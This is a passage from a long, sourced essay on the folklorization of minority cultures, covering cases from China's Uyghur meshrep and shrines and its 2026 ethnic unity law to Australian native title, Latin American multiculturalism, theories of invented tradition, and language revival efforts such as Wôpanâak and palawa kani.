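China borrowed the Soviet framework after 1949. Officials reduced hundreds of groups to 56 recognized ones, including the Han majority (Mountcastle 2010, *Safeguarding Intangible Cultural Heritage and the Inevitability of Loss*). The other 55 had more than 125 million members at the 2020 census, almost nine per cent of the population. They have long appeared in official culture as people who sing and dance.

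In The Diplomat's *China's Commodification of Minorities*, Natasha Mikles, a scholar of Tibetan religion, describes how the tourism bureau barred her from Tibetan areas of Sichuan, citing "floods" that she later found had not stopped other foreign tourists. She spent three weeks in Yunnan province instead, with a Communist Party member as her guide. In Kunming she attended *Dynamic Yunnan*, a sold-out show with hundreds of dancers and drummers. It was created by Yang Liping, a dancer from the Bai minority, and is billed as preserving dying dances. Mikles thought it made minorities look either highly sexualized or childlike. The Tibetan number portrayed Tibetans as too busy with Buddhist devotion to look after their health or livelihood, and she noticed no Tibetans among its dancers. Afterwards her driver remarked that minority people dance before they can walk.

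At the nearby Yunnan Minorities Village, each minority has a pavilion with houses, temples and performers in exaggerated dress, and the presenters joked about the simplicity of village life. In the old towns further on, young Han women rented costumes and hired photographers, usually local minority men. One customer was given a Tibetan prayer wheel as part of her outfit and kept tossing it in the air and trying to catch it. When Mikles asked her guide whether a member of a minority could ever become general secretary of the Party, the guide took some time to understand the question and then said no.

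Mikles saw what officials were willing to show one foreigner, and she reports no interviews with the dancers, so her account is good evidence about the display but weak evidence about what the performers think of it. Yang presumably had a large say in her own show, and the photographers were at least earning money. Mikles worried more about what was happening off stage. During her trip the authorities closed one of the last private schools that taught partly in Tibetan. As a student at Tibet University some fifteen years earlier, she had watched Tibetan friends meet every Friday night to dance the circle dances of their home villages, and she could no longer find out whether anyone still did.

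She cites the scholar Colin Mackerras, who observed that the state gives less support to the performing traditions of groups it suspects of separatism. The Uyghurs are an exception, because China has promoted their music despite suspecting them more than almost any other group.

Promoting a tradition can also be a way to weaken the claim of people across a border who share it, because a UNESCO entry in China's name presents the tradition as part of China's heritage. In 2009 UNESCO listed *Manas*, the oral epic of the Kyrgyz, on China's nomination, although most Kyrgyz live in Kyrgyzstan, which obtained its own entry four years later. Mambetturdu Mambetakun, a leading *Manas* researcher, disappeared in 2018. In 2022 Chinese government organizations used the epic to promote the "pluralistic unity" of the Chinese nation, according to The China Project's *Documenting the destruction of Uyghur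 and Kirghiz culture in China*.

Scholarship on buildings can serve the same end. Harris (2022), in *Uyghur Heritage under China's "Antireligious Extremism" Campaigns*, describes a state-funded study that traced the structure of Uyghur mosques to ancient Buddhist monasteries, which would tie them to a history that China shares. Another researcher linked them to the mosques of the Fergana Valley in Uzbekistan. That link is much more recent, since many of the Uyghur mosques were renovated under a ruler from Fergana who controlled the region from 1865 to 1877 and whom official accounts seldom mention.

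### Muqam, meshrep and the closed shrines

The Uyghurs are a Turkic-speaking and mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, in north-western China. Their *muqam*, a repertoire of classical suites, is on UNESCO's Representative List, and their *meshrep*, a community gathering, has been on its list of heritage in need of urgent safeguarding since 2010. A meshrep includes music, dancing and storytelling, but it is also a way for a community to govern some of its own affairs. UNESCO's own description compares it to a classroom and to a court, where the host settles conflicts and upholds moral standards.

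According to Harris and Elkun (2023), in *The Complicity of Heritage*, Chinese authorities have suppressed grassroots meshrep for thirty years, sometimes violently, apparently because of the same community values that UNESCO praises. Jones (2023), who summarizes their work, mentions a meshrep movement in the city of Gulja in the 1990s. Its suppression was part of the background to a massacre there in 1997.

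UNESCO asked the ethnomusicologist Rachel Harris to examine the meshrep nomination. She told Taipei Times (2021) that she had objected because she thought meshrep could then survive only as a folkloric presentation. UNESCO listed it anyway. China then banned grassroots gatherings, and villages got official meshrep centres, with slogans such as "Everyone let's dance" on the walls. In 2014 officials in Aqsu prefecture used meshrep in a campaign against religious extremism.

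The suppression of meshrep was well under way in Gulja more than a decade before the listing, so the listing cannot have started it. The listing may have made the suppression easier to deny, since a government with official meshrep centres in its villages can say that it is safeguarding meshrep. Vimbuza also had admirers who wanted only the dance, but in Xinjiang such admirers had the power to ban the other parts of meshrep.

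An official meshrep fails the tests of purpose and control over change, because officials decide why people meet and what happens there. The result for transmission is probably mixed, since young people may still learn the tunes. The result for stakes is odd, because people in Aqsu did have something at stake, but it had nothing to do with how well the evening went. They may have attended a meshrep against extremism because it seemed unwise to stay at home, whereas guests at the Cranmer potlatch risked jail by attending.

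Something similar happened to Uyghur shrines. Pilgrims used to visit the tombs of saints to pray, weep, hear the saint's story and share a meal. Tens of thousands came each year to Ordam, in the desert between Kashgar and Yarkand, until the authorities banned its festival in 1997. Sultan Qirmish Sayid, a shrine beside an ancient forest and a healing spring, became a protected heritage site in 1982. According to the folklorist Rahile Dawut, who spent her career documenting the shrines, a tourist company later took it over and charged an entry fee that most pilgrims could not afford, while Han visitors picnicked and drank alcohol on sacred ground. At other shrines, pilgrims could still come in the 2000s, but officials stopped them from reciting the saints' histories and confiscated the texts. The last major shrine festival closed in 2013.

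### How strong the evidence on Xinjiang is

Harris and Dawut did long-term fieldwork, so their descriptions of the shrines and village gatherings rest on what they saw and people they knew. Official records confirm the UNESCO listings and the inclusion of mosques and shrines on China's own heritage lists. The scale of what happened after 2016 is harder to establish, because independent researchers can no longer work freely in the region. Harris reports an estimate of 1.8 million people in arbitrary detention. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimates that up to 80 per cent of mosques, shrines and cemeteries have been damaged or destroyed since 2017.

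Some of the most detailed accounts come from the Uyghur Human Rights Project, a Washington advocacy group. It published the report by Harris and Elkun, so the group's accounts and Harris's fieldwork are not independent sources. Harris's judgement on the meshrep listing has an advantage over most because she made it before the consequences were known.

The Chinese government denies or plays down most of these findings. It says that its measures are necessary against terrorism, and that it has to manage Uyghur culture to protect it from religious extremists and hostile foreign forces. Harris acknowledges that there have been violent attacks in the region, but argues that they never amounted to organized resistance. The security argument doesn't explain the treatment of the shrines well. Islamists reject shrine worship as a departure from true Islam, so pilgrims were unlikely recruits for them.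 The argument also doesn't explain why some shrines closed to worshippers but stayed open to tourists.

### The ethnic unity law of 2026

For decades, Chinese law at least promised minorities more than the chance to perform their culture. The Regional Ethnic Autonomy Law of 1984 provided for education in minority languages and warned against Han chauvinism. On 12 March 2026, the national legislature adopted a very different law, on promoting ethnic unity and progress, by 2,756 votes to three with three abstentions, according to JURIST's *China passes 'ethnic unity' law critics say threatens minority rights*. It took effect on 1 July.

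Official accounts present the law as a way to bring cohesion and prosperity to all 56 ethnic groups. Li Hongzhong, a vice chairman of the legislature's standing committee, said it writes into law the aim of "fostering a strong sense of community for the Chinese nation", according to Xinhua's *China adopts law to promote ethnic unity and development* (2026).

China's new ethnic unity law requires Mandarin in preschool and requires public bodies and private firms to display Chinese characters more prominently than minority scripts. It also makes the "forging of national identity" part of official work with families. *China's New Ethnic Unity Law* (2026), from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, calls this a turn from nominal autonomy to assimilation and notes that the warning against Han chauvinism is gone. AsiaNews' *What Xi Jinping's new law on ethnic groups in China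 says* (2026) reports that the law treats Han identity as the trunk of a tree and other cultures as its branches and leaves. A Reuters photograph from the day of the vote shows a delegate in minority costume outside the session.

A shared language does help people from minority regions find work elsewhere, and a school can teach Mandarin without dropping Mongolian. But people in Inner Mongolia had already shown that they minded losing their language, even though nobody had threatened their songs. When officials expanded teaching in Chinese in elementary schools there in 2020, widespread protests and boycotts followed, and the Party then purged Mongolian officials it considered half-hearted. The Tumbuka in Malawi had also named language among the things they feared losing.

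Years before the law, Mountcastle argued that when officials present one piece of a culture as the whole culture, they draw attention away from threats to the people who produced it, including threats to their livelihoods and rights. Talk of globalization can have the same effect because it makes the loss seem like nobody's decision, even though somebody plainly decides which language an Inner Mongolian school teaches in.

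### The Yorta Yorta claim

Liberal states can still hold a minority to an old picture of its culture when its claim to land depends on that picture, though they now rarely ban its gatherings. In 1992 the High Court of Australia ruled in the *Mabo* case that Indigenous people's rights to land could survive British annexation. The Native Title Act 1993 defined these as rights that people have under the traditional laws they acknowledge and the traditional customs they observe. Claimants therefore have to prove to a court that their laws and customs are traditional.

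The Yorta Yorta people claimed public land and waters along the Murray River, on the border of Victoria and New South Wales. In 1998 the trial judge, Howard Olney, rejected the claim, finding that the "tide of history" had washed away any real observance of their traditional customs. He relied heavily for his account of those customs on a book by Edward Curr, a settler who had grazed sheep in the area in the 1840s and published his recollections about forty years later. Olney gave the book more weight than much of the claimants' testimony about their own past.

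The claimants said they protected old shell mounds and scarred trees and took only the food they needed from the land. Olney did not accept these as traditional customs. He saw no evidence that the mounds had mattered to the claimants' ancestors, and Curr had described those ancestors as wasteful with food. Olney also drew on an 1881 petition in which 42 Aboriginal people asked the governor for land to farm because settlers had taken everything within their tribal boundaries. He took this as evidence that they had given up their traditional way of life. The petition could equally be evidence that people who had lost their hunting grounds were looking for a way to stay together on their own country.

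The High Court dismissed the final appeal in December 2002, by five judges to two. The leading judgment allowed for some change in customs, but held that the rules must come from a society that existed before the British claimed sovereignty, and that its members must have kept observing them substantially without interruption. It reasoned that if a society stops living by its laws, both the society and the laws cease to exist. Descendants who later take up the same rules have created a new society with new rules, so they cannot claim the old title.

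There is a serious legal argument for counting an interruption in traditional law against native title claimants. The court recognizes rights that people already had under their own law rather than granting new ones, so if that law has lapsed, there seems to be nothing left to recognize. A judge also has to apply the act that parliament passed. But the settlers and officials who took the land caused most of the interruption, and the rule applies whoever caused it. The salvage collectors likewise ignored the cause.

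Under the four tests, a judge would consider whether Yorta Yorta people protect the shell mounds for their own reasons, teach their children to do it, decide for themselves how to do it, and lose something if they fail, rather than whether Curr saw them do it in the 1840s. A practice could pass even if it began in 1950, and a very old one could fail if people kept it up only to impress a court. The tests are a poor substitute for the statute because they cannot show that a right is older than the Crown's. They do show that the legal question is very different from whether a culture is alive.

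### Povinelli on recognition

The anthropologist Elizabeth Povinelli, who had worked on land claims with Aboriginal people in northern Australia, published *The Cunning of Recognition* in the same year as the High Court's decision. She argued that colonial governments pressed Indigenous people to become like the settlers, while multicultural governments press them to be authentic by a standard that nobody can meet. In court, they must explain an ancient law to a judge, in English and usually through a barrister, without seeming to have been changed by the history that brought them there. This standard assumes essentialism, the idea that a people has a fixed inner nature that its true members and customs must show.

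In Povinelli's account, the standard also limits how different claimants can be. They must be different enough to count as traditional, but their customs must not disgust the majority. A creation story about a river will help a claim, but a traditional punishment by spearing will not. Claimants have to meet both conditions, and if they fail, it looks like a defect in their culture. The process also lets the nation feel that it has faced up to its past.

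Judges have since recognized native title over more than a third of Australia. Many claimants have therefore satisfied them, so "nobody" is too strong, at least as a description of the courts. Much of that land, however, is in the remote north and west, where settlers were fewer and often came later. The rule is hardest on those whose ancestors lost the most, which supports the core of Povinelli's argument, though not its strongest version. Outside the courts, the Yorta Yorta signed an agreement with the state of Victoria in 2010 that gave them a part in managing Barmah National Park, which lies within the area they had claimed.

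### The permitted Indian

In Latin America, the anthropologist Charles Hale found governments that treated culture and power as separate matters, somewhat as Soviet officials had. He worked in Guatemala in the years around the 1996 peace accords. The army had killed many thousands of Maya civilians during the war, but the state had begun to recognize Maya languages and identity. Governments across the region were making similar concessions while opening their economies to the market. Hale called this combination "neoliberal multiculturalism". The policy surprised people on the left, who had expected such governments to want everyone to be identical consumers.

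Hale took the term *indio permitido*, or "permitted Indian", from the Bolivian sociologist Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui. The permitted Indian asks for bilingual schools, respect for ceremonies and an end to discrimination, and may get them, along with a job in a ministry or a grant from a development bank. Those who ask for a large redistribution of land or for political power fall outside this category, and officials describe them as radical or ungrateful. Hale saw some value in the cultural rights but feared that they would divide Indigenous movements, because leaders who had won something would have a reason to distance themselves from those who asked for more.

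His argument is hard to test if every concession counts as a way of heading off a larger one. But it can be tested by taking the line literally and looking for rights to land or power that states have granted despite it. In 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Nicaragua to mark out and title the land of Awas Tingni, an Indigenous community whose forest the government had licensed to a logging company. The community received its title seven years later. In 2005 Bolivians elected Evo Morales, an Aymara union leader, as president. These cases show that the line can move, although both took years of struggle.

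Klekot retells the anthropologist Hylton White's account of watching a group of Bushmen in South Africa perform for tourists in a mock nomad camp. The men demonstrated bows and arrows, and the women made ostrich-shell beads. When the tourists went to their luxury "Bushman huts", the performers changed from loincloths into Western clothes and went home to a slum. Their leader told White that he wanted tourists to see him and know who he was, because the group's way of life could survive only in the memory of people who had seen it. Klekot concludes that people adopt a folkloric image of themselves when they see no real chance of changing their situation and want to change it symbolically.

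The leader, Dawid Kruiper, became one of the leaders of a land claim by the ǂKhomani San. In 1999 the government agreed to hand over about 40,000 hectares of farmland near the Kalahari park from which their families had been forced out. Under South African law, claimants had to show that they had lost land through racial discrimination since 1913, but not that they had kept up their customs without a break. The performances had helped to make the group known. But the anthropologist Steven Robins, who studied the settlement soon afterwards, found that the image they had performed persisted on the farms, where the community was splitting into "traditional" and "Western" Bushmen.

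## If all traditions change, what exactly can be lost?

The judges who rejected the Yorta Yorta claim wanted a tradition that had continued unbroken from the past. People who complain about folklorization often seem to want the same thing. They compare Galičnik's weekend wedding with the earlier eight-day wedding and treat the longer one as the original. But villagers had presumably altered the eight-day wedding many times, and nobody can say when it took its final form. Since the 1960s, several scholars have argued that there never was an original, and that much of the complaint therefore fails.

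### Against the pure original

Hermann Bausinger's 1966 essay denied that folklorists could separate first-hand from second-hand tradition. It also, as Hafstein explains, listed what people dislike about folklorism: performers act "as if", give new things an artificial patina, and presume that the culture on show was once whole and original. Bausinger pointed out that the critics make the same presumption. Someone who calls the harvest song on the stage a fake must have in mind a true harvest song, complete and untouched, which is as imaginary as the one in the festival brochure. He concluded that folklorism and the criticism of it are "in the long run identical".

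He also thought the critics were objecting to the spread of a taste that had once been exclusive. French aristocrats had a passion for village life in the 1770s, when it became fashionable to hold rural festivals that crowned a girl for her chastity. By the 1960s, according to surveys that the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu analysed, this nostalgia was typical of shopkeepers, clerks and junior executives, and folk dancing was one of their typical pastimes. Snobbery may well explain the tone of some criticism, but the critics could still be right that a village has lost its wedding.

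*The Invention of Tradition* (Hobsbawm and Ranger 1983) collects cases of rituals that look ancient but are not. In the introduction, the historian Eric Hobsbawm defines an invented tradition as a set of symbolic practices that teach values by repetition and imply a largely fictitious continuity with the past. The British monarch's Christmas broadcast began in 1932. In nineteenth-century Switzerland, schoolmasters wrote patriotic songs in the style of old folk songs for choirs to sing at national festivals. Such examples weaken any argument that a practice deserves respect simply because it is old, because the practice may be recent.

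Hobsbawm did not think that everything was invented, however. He contrasted tradition, which is supposed to stay the same, with "custom", which can change as long as it appears to follow precedent. Villagers who claim a piece of common land "from time immemorial" may really be reporting how their latest struggle with the landlord turned out. In a courtroom, custom is what the judges do, and tradition is the wig and robe they wear. He added that objects become free for symbolic use once they have lost their practical use, so a cavalry officer's spurs matter more to the dress uniform when there are no horses. This describes well how a form becomes separated from a practice, regardless of how old the form is.

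The anthropologists Richard Handler and Jocelyn Linnekin wanted to drop even this distinction. In a 1984 article, they argued that people always decide in the present what belongs to their tradition, by selecting and reinterpreting. They held that no unchanging core lies beneath these interpretations, so we cannot call one tradition genuine and another spurious.

The sociologist Edward Shils wrote that an idea is "lost" if nobody takes it up. Handler (1984), in *Creating Tradition*, replied that this assumes the idea once had an identity apart from anyone's interpretation of it. One could just as well say that a tradition is lost every time somebody reinterprets it. Handler also reviewed Michael Herzfeld's study of folklorists in nineteenth-century Greece, who counted a custom as properly Greek if they could link it to antiquity. The new state owed its existence partly to European patrons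 who admired the ancient Greeks and doubted that the modern ones were their descendants. Folklorists with other concerns would have counted different customs as Greek.

Plant argues in *Secret, Powerful, and the Stuff of Legends* that both theories have weaknesses. Hobsbawm needs historical records to separate custom from invention, but for many peoples the records don't go back nearly as far as the custom. Handler and Linnekin developed their theory from Quebec and Hawaii, cases that strongly favoured it because national movements there were reviving a past.

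"Invented" also sounds like "fake" to most people. When Allan Hanson published a study of Maori oral tradition, a New Zealand newspaper ran the headline "US Expert Says Maori Culture Invented". This impression can hurt Indigenous claims in court. In its 1996 *Van der Peet* decision, the Supreme Court of Canada used the time of first contact with Europeans as the reference point for deciding whether an Aboriginal woman had a right to sell fish. As long as judges look for an original version of a culture, research showing that no people has one will mainly help the lawyers opposing such claims.

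### Who decides what counts as the same

In *Waiting for Foucault, Still* (2002), the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins complained that scholars judge cultural revivals by a double standard. During the Renaissance, in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, European scholars and artists set out to revive an ancient culture that they claimed as their ancestors' and did not fully understand. They wrote history in the style of Livy and put the fronts of pagan temples on Christian churches. Their revival is called a rebirth, but when formerly colonized peoples do something similar, scholars see a counterfeit past put together for political effect.

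He also described the imperial shrine at Ise in Japan. Builders rebuild it every twenty years on alternating sites, with new wood and the proper rituals at each step. The cycle once lapsed for more than 150 years, and the buildings and tools have changed somewhat. Yet in Japanese tradition, it has been the same shrine since the seventh century. If the test were original materials, the shrine would count as new, while Tintern Abbey would pass because its stones are old. By the standard of Ise, however, Tintern Abbey is no longer Tintern Abbey because it is a ruin.

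The shrine at Ise helps to answer Handler. He is right that it is the same shrine only because people count it as the same. But the people who rebuild it have a fairly definite idea of what it would mean to fail. If nobody were left who knew the joinery or the rituals, they would have lost something by their own standard, and they could recognize the loss without believing that the shrine has an essence.

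Elsewhere Sahlins argued that peoples often take up foreign goods and ideas for their own ends. Yupik hunters in Alaska, for example, used their wages to buy snowmobiles and outboard motors so they could keep hunting. Dan Cranmer's pool tables also fit this argument, but the argument holds only where people control which goods they accept and what they do with them.

### Mourning what one's own side destroyed

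Renato Rosaldo, who did fieldwork among the Ilongot of the northern Philippines, was suspicious of people who mourn lost cultures. In *Culture & Truth* (1993), he used the term "imperialist nostalgia" for the regret people feel over ways of life they themselves have changed or destroyed. He thought this regret was persuasive because most nostalgia is harmless. A colonial officer who misses the old days sounds like anyone remembering childhood, and so seems like a bystander.

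One of his examples is Wilfrid Turnbull, a lieutenant in the constabulary under American rule. In 1909 and 1910 Turnbull hunted the Ilongots who had killed an American ethnographer. He destroyed one settlement "to the very last camote [sweet potato] plant" and killed a man there, by his own account in self-defence. His 1909 report also recommended giving the Ilongots ploughs and building trails to connect them with the outside. He later returned as a prospector, and in 1937 published an article about what he had found. He wrote that the condition of the people and houses in one place was "a shock", and that if this was a necessary stage of progress, it would be better to leave the Ilongots to their own way of life.

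Rosaldo saw the same mood in anthropologists, including himself and his wife Michelle. His argument undermines the mourner's claim to innocence and gives a reason to doubt that the past was as harmonious as the mourner describes. But it doesn't show that nothing was destroyed. Turnbull's regret is suspect because he did destroy a settlement. Rosaldo wrote that the prediction that "primitive" peoples would vanish has been "sometimes false and sometimes true". The Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest proved very resilient, while many of the Philippine groups known as Negritos disappeared.

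### Everyone a folklorist

Hafstein made the most favorable case for folklorization, in his wider sense of the word. His jeans are stamped inside the pocket with a note that they are an American tradition and a symbol of the West. Menus, hotel brochures and cigarette advertisements carry similar notes on the history and meaning of what is being sold. The folklorist Konrad Köstlin had observed that more and more of modern life is interpreted. Laurent Sébastien Fournier writes that in Provence, folklorists' knowledge has gradually become part of how local people see their own culture and describe it to newcomers.

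Hafstein argues, roughly, that modern societies study themselves and that what they learn flows back into everyday life. People who have absorbed this knowledge look at their own customs partly from outside, as a folklorist would. In Hafstein's view, this was always the aim of folklore studies, since the early collectors wanted people to sing the collected songs again. A folklorist who deplores folklorization is therefore deploring the discipline's success, although Hafstein admits that the knowledge tends to spread without its critical side and often ends up in marketing.

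If Hafstein is right, self-consciousness about a custom cannot be a sign that the custom is dead, because nearly everyone is self-conscious about nearly everything. This would refute the idea that outside attention spoils unreflecting villagers. Hafstein also warned that safeguarding had endangered vimbuza healing, objecting that the festival dancers go through the motions for an audience that has not come for healing. The two positions are compatible because this objection does not depend on the ritual's purity. A patient who needs treatment can make the same objection without caring whether the ritual is ancient.

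### A complaint that needs no original

Many complaints in this field do not depend on the practice being old. Even if the people of Hondarribia had made up the Alarde only ten years before the ministry took an interest in it, the order to repeat it for spectators would have been just as much of an imposition. To show that people lost control of a practice, one has to compare who controlled it before and after a particular intervention. The practice may have been changing constantly beforehand, as long as the people who did it were the ones changing it.

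The means of teaching can disappear in the same sense. Antoni Beksiak found almost no Polish village fiddlers born after the early 1930s who had mastered the mazurka rhythms. Fiddlers and dancers could tell who was able to play for a wedding, which is an answer to Handler if he asks what makes this one skill when every fiddler played differently. Once nobody can play for a wedding, the next generation has fewer options, including changing the style.

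Handler and Linnekin's theory may even strengthen the complaint. If a tradition exists only in people's continual reinterpretation of it, then it matters a great deal who reinterprets it. On this theory, a tourist board that writes a fixed script for a ceremony takes over the reinterpretation that makes up the tradition, even though there was no essence to damage.

Elders, landlords and priests have always controlled a good deal of culture, and women in Hondarribia had little say over the parade before any ministry was involved. Critics who complain of lost control should therefore not assume a golden age when "the people" controlled their culture, which would bring back the idea of a pure original in another form. They can claim only that particular people had more say over a practice before a change than after it, which a historian can check.

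The four tests avoid the objections to authenticity because none of them depends on how old a practice is, where it came from, or whether it has stayed the same. Hobsbawm's invented traditions can therefore pass, including his own example of English carols. According to the folk-song scholar A. L. Lloyd, people stopped making new folk carols in the seventeenth century, and middle-class collectors later revived the old ones for churches and women's institutes. Before long, boys were singing them on doorsteps in the hope of a reward, which gave the singing a purpose and something at stake. Even so, the tests may not always give good answers, and some cases are difficult for them.

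### Performing for a living

Bendix asks why people should not earn a living by displaying their ethnicity, as others do by fishing, farming or mining. Her example comes from Margaret Sarkissian's study of the Portuguese Settlement in Malacca, a Malaysian city that Portugal once ruled. Residents perform for visitors in a blend of Portuguese and Malaysian styles. Some younger residents told Sarkissian openly that they valued the economic benefit.

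Earning money is as legitimate a purpose as any other, and it gives the performers a reason to do the job well. If younger people learn the dances from older ones, transmission is intact too. Control is harder to judge. By Bendix's account, a new Malaysian policy shaped the project, and the local upper class eventually accepted the folk image as well. We would need to know whether the dancers could change the programme against the wishes of the government or the upper class, and how else they could earn a living if they refused to dance.

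This case also exposes a problem with the test of control. A miner does not decide where the shaft goes, and most employees have little say over what they make. Read strictly, the test would deny that much ordinary work is a living practice. That may be right, but then a dancer with a fixed script has the same grievance as a miner or a waiter, and the grievance isn't specifically cultural. Any cultural loss concerns what the dancers do outside work. The Runa musicians of Ecuador, for example, sold discs to tourists and listened to the same songs at home.

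### Giving up the songs

When Rosaldo was among the Ilongots in 1969, an evangelical missionary told him with nostalgia how the people used to sing their own songs all the time. Her converts had given the songs up on purpose. They said the songs tugged at their hearts and awakened their old ways, which had included headhunting.

Under the definition of a living practice, anyone may drop a custom, so the converts seem to have passed the test of control when they stopped singing. They had a clear reason, and they understood the songs better than any visitor who might have wanted to record them. They did not think they could simply keep the melodies and leave out the headhunting, as a well-meaning heritage officer might have proposed, because to them the melodies still held too much of the practice to be safe.

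The decision may not have been entirely free. Missionaries had worked in the area since the mid-1950s, and the one who missed the songs also fondly remembered a time before shop-made shirts, though she had handed out many of them herself. Rosaldo describes how an Ilongot man in grief used to take a head so that he could throw away his anger along with it. The pressure grew after the Philippine government declared martial law in 1972. Ilongots heard that headhunters would face a firing squad, and they stopped. Some then considered becoming Christians as another way of coping with a death. Christianity comforted them with the belief that the dead had gone to a better place, but they were making this choice after the state had ended the headhunting they would otherwise have turned to.

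### When only the stage version should survive

Few people would want the state to bring back headhunting. Several peoples in Nagaland, in north-east India, used to take heads, and men in warrior dress now perform war dances at the Hornbill Festival, which the state government has held every December since 2000. These dances fail all four tests as a way of dealing with enemies, and neighbouring communities are better off without headhunting. The dances may well pass the tests as dancing, depending on who teaches them and who decides the programme.

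Here the tests correctly identify a replacement, but they give no reason to regret it. Whether to regret it depends on whom the custom harmed and whether they had agreed to it. The victims of headhunting raids had not agreed to them. Vimbuza is a harder case because the patients are usually willing, but critics worry that they will miss better treatment. It also matters who calls a custom harmful, as the potlatch ban showed.

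A custom and whatever replaced it both have to be judged by what they did to people, so pointing out how cruel the old ways were doesn't settle all such cases. Rosaldo criticizes the writer Marshall Berman for recommending this as a cure for nostalgia. He finds it odd that someone living in the age of napalm and concentration camps should credit modernity with wiping out brutality.

### Wishes formed under pressure

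All of these cases become harder to judge when the pressure has also shaped what people want. A fisherman may sincerely say that he would rather dance for tourists, because the fish have gone. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, and usually illustrate it with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The test of purpose is hard to apply here because it depends on whose reasons people are acting on, and the fisherman is acting on his own reasons even though someone else may have left him with no others.

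If we excluded wishes that people formed under pressure, hardly any would remain. A boy who grew up admiring headhunters did not choose his ambitions freely either. Excluding such wishes would also let an outsider overrule the converts by announcing what they really wanted, much as officials and missionaries had done before.

Later events sometimes show whether people consented to losing a practice. When Canada dropped the potlatch ban, a chief held a public potlatch within two years, so the earlier quiet had not been consent. The Ilongot case can't be checked this way, because headhunting will not be made legal. Time also weakens the evidence. People who have only ever known a weekend wedding may love it, run it themselves and teach it to their children. It would then be a living practice by the four tests, although their great-grandparents might have wept at it. The tests can be used to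 describe what each generation has, but not to decide which generation should be the judge.

The tests are also hard to apply when nobody exerts pressure deliberately. Suppose that parents in a growing town freely choose, for good reasons, to speak the national language to their children because schools and employers use it. Two generations later no one can speak the old language, though most of the parents would have liked their grandchildren to speak both. Each family controlled what it spoke at home, but the speakers had no way of deciding as a group, so it is hard to say that anyone took control from them. The retired civil servant in Malawi who told Lisa Gilman that everything starts at home was right about each household, but a family that kept up the language alone in the town would have had nobody else to speak it to.

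## Can a preserved form become a living practice again?

The grandchildren in a town that gave up its language may want it back. By then they might have a dictionary, some recordings and a few prayers an elderly relative knows by heart. Whether this is enough depends on what they are trying to revive. The Wampanoag people of Massachusetts had a large archive but nobody who spoke the language. Hawaiians who wanted to sail to Tahiti without instruments had chants and old drawings of canoes, and they found a man from elsewhere in the Pacific who still navigated that way.

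### A language rebuilt from documents

The Wampanoag had stopped speaking their language, Wôpanâak, by the 1860s, after epidemics, schooling in English and the loss of their land (Constantine 2026, in *Language Reclamation*). In 1993 Jessie Little Doe Baird, a social worker from the Mashpee tribe, and Helen Manning, an Aquinnah elder, founded a project to revive it. Baird had no training in linguistics, so she took a master's degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where she worked with the linguist Kenneth Hale.

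Few languages that have lost their speakers left as much writing as Wôpanâak. In 1663 the missionary John Eliot published a Bible in the language, the first Bible printed in North America. Wampanoag speakers translated it, and their people soon used the new alphabet for deeds, wills, petitions and letters. Constantine points out that these documents contain words for relatives and land that the missionary texts alone could not have supplied.

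The documents did not make clear how the language sounded. Early writers marked stress inconsistently, and the same accent might indicate a stressed vowel or a long one. The linguist Norvin Richards used many lines of Eliot's verse translation of the Psalms to infer the stress rules, because the verse is iambic and its strong beats should fall on stressed syllables. To work out the sounds themselves, Baird and Hale compared Wôpanâak with related Algonquian languages, some of which people still speak. They also had to devise a consistent spelling, in which the figure 8 represents the "oo" in "boot". Baird wrote *musshoan*, the word for a boat in a 1707 word list, as *mush8n*. The project's dictionary now has more than 10,000 words.

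At least 500 students have taken classes since 1993, from preschoolers to salaried apprentices who learn the language full time and then teach it, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Bringing a Language Back from the Dead* (2025). Baird thinks that about nine people know it well enough to "bring other people along". A booklet by the Wôpanâak Language Reclamation Project (2025) lists seven certified speakers, while The Christian Science Monitor's *The Mashpee Wampanoag Tribe reclaims its language* reported more than 100 speakers in 2020. The counts probably differ because people mean different things by "speaker". The project wants its teachers to reach at least "Intermediate High" on a standard American scale, which is well below a native speaker's level.

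Baird's daughter Mae, born in 2004, is the language's first native speaker in more than a century. By 2025 she was a university student and vice president of the project's board.

The project also opened an immersion school in 2016, which had 25 pupils when Cultural Survival described it. The Mashpee Wampanoag Tribe took over the school in April 2023. It still teaches the language but is no longer the project's immersion school. This may be a setback, because children learn a language faster when their teachers use it for everything. In December 2025 the school was enrolling children aged from nearly three to six.

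Leanne Hinton, a linguist who has worked on reviving Native American languages, doubts that everyone in a community will ever speak such a language again. She told The Saturday Evening Post that she expects a few people in each generation to become specialists, so that others can always learn from them. Wôpanâak would still be a living practice by the four tests, since Wampanoag people learn it for their own reasons and run the teaching themselves. But the practice would be smaller than the one that ended in the nineteenth century, in which people used the language for everyday things like quarreling over a boundary or calling a child in to eat.

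### Why good records are not enough

Aboriginal Tasmanians had much less to work with. British colonists destroyed or removed most of the communities that spoke the island's eight to sixteen languages. George Augustus Robinson, who recorded the most words, also shipped the survivors to offshore islands. More than twenty Europeans left word lists, many of which are unreliable. A surgeon wrote down the phrase *yah! tahwattya* five times, with translations that included "cough" and "greeting". Some people have since used it as a greeting, but Constantine thinks it most probably meant something like "Hello, I'm sick" and came from a word for an illness that the colonists had brought.

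At a workshop in 1994, the community and the linguist Terry Crowley concluded that nobody had recorded any one language well enough to revive it alone, so the community decided to combine what it could recover from all of them into one language, *palawa kani*. Its researchers studied how each recorder misheard words. They compared Robinson's spellings of words from mainland Australia with other people's spellings and with sound recordings to learn which sounds he tended to miss. Three generations of children have now learned palawa kani from infancy, and the community distributes the dictionary only among its own members. No Tasmanian spoke this language in 1800, so it is partly an invented tradition, but that does not count against it under the four tests.

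The Ainu language of Sakhalin, an island north of Japan, was recorded far better than the languages of Tasmania. The Polish ethnographer Bronisław Piłsudski recorded Ainu speech on wax cylinders in about 1903, and researchers restored 62 of them in 1983. The linguist Kyōko Murasaki then spent a decade recording Take Asai, the last fluent speaker, who died in 1994. Yet Murasaki considers a full revival unrealistic, because parents have not taught the language to their children for three generations and no community in Japan needs it. She proposes seminars, research on place names and good care of the tapes. Aboriginal Tasmanians had only a few barely audible cylinders and badly spelled written records, but some of their children now speak the revived language, so the quality of the records evidently does not determine whether a language can be revived.

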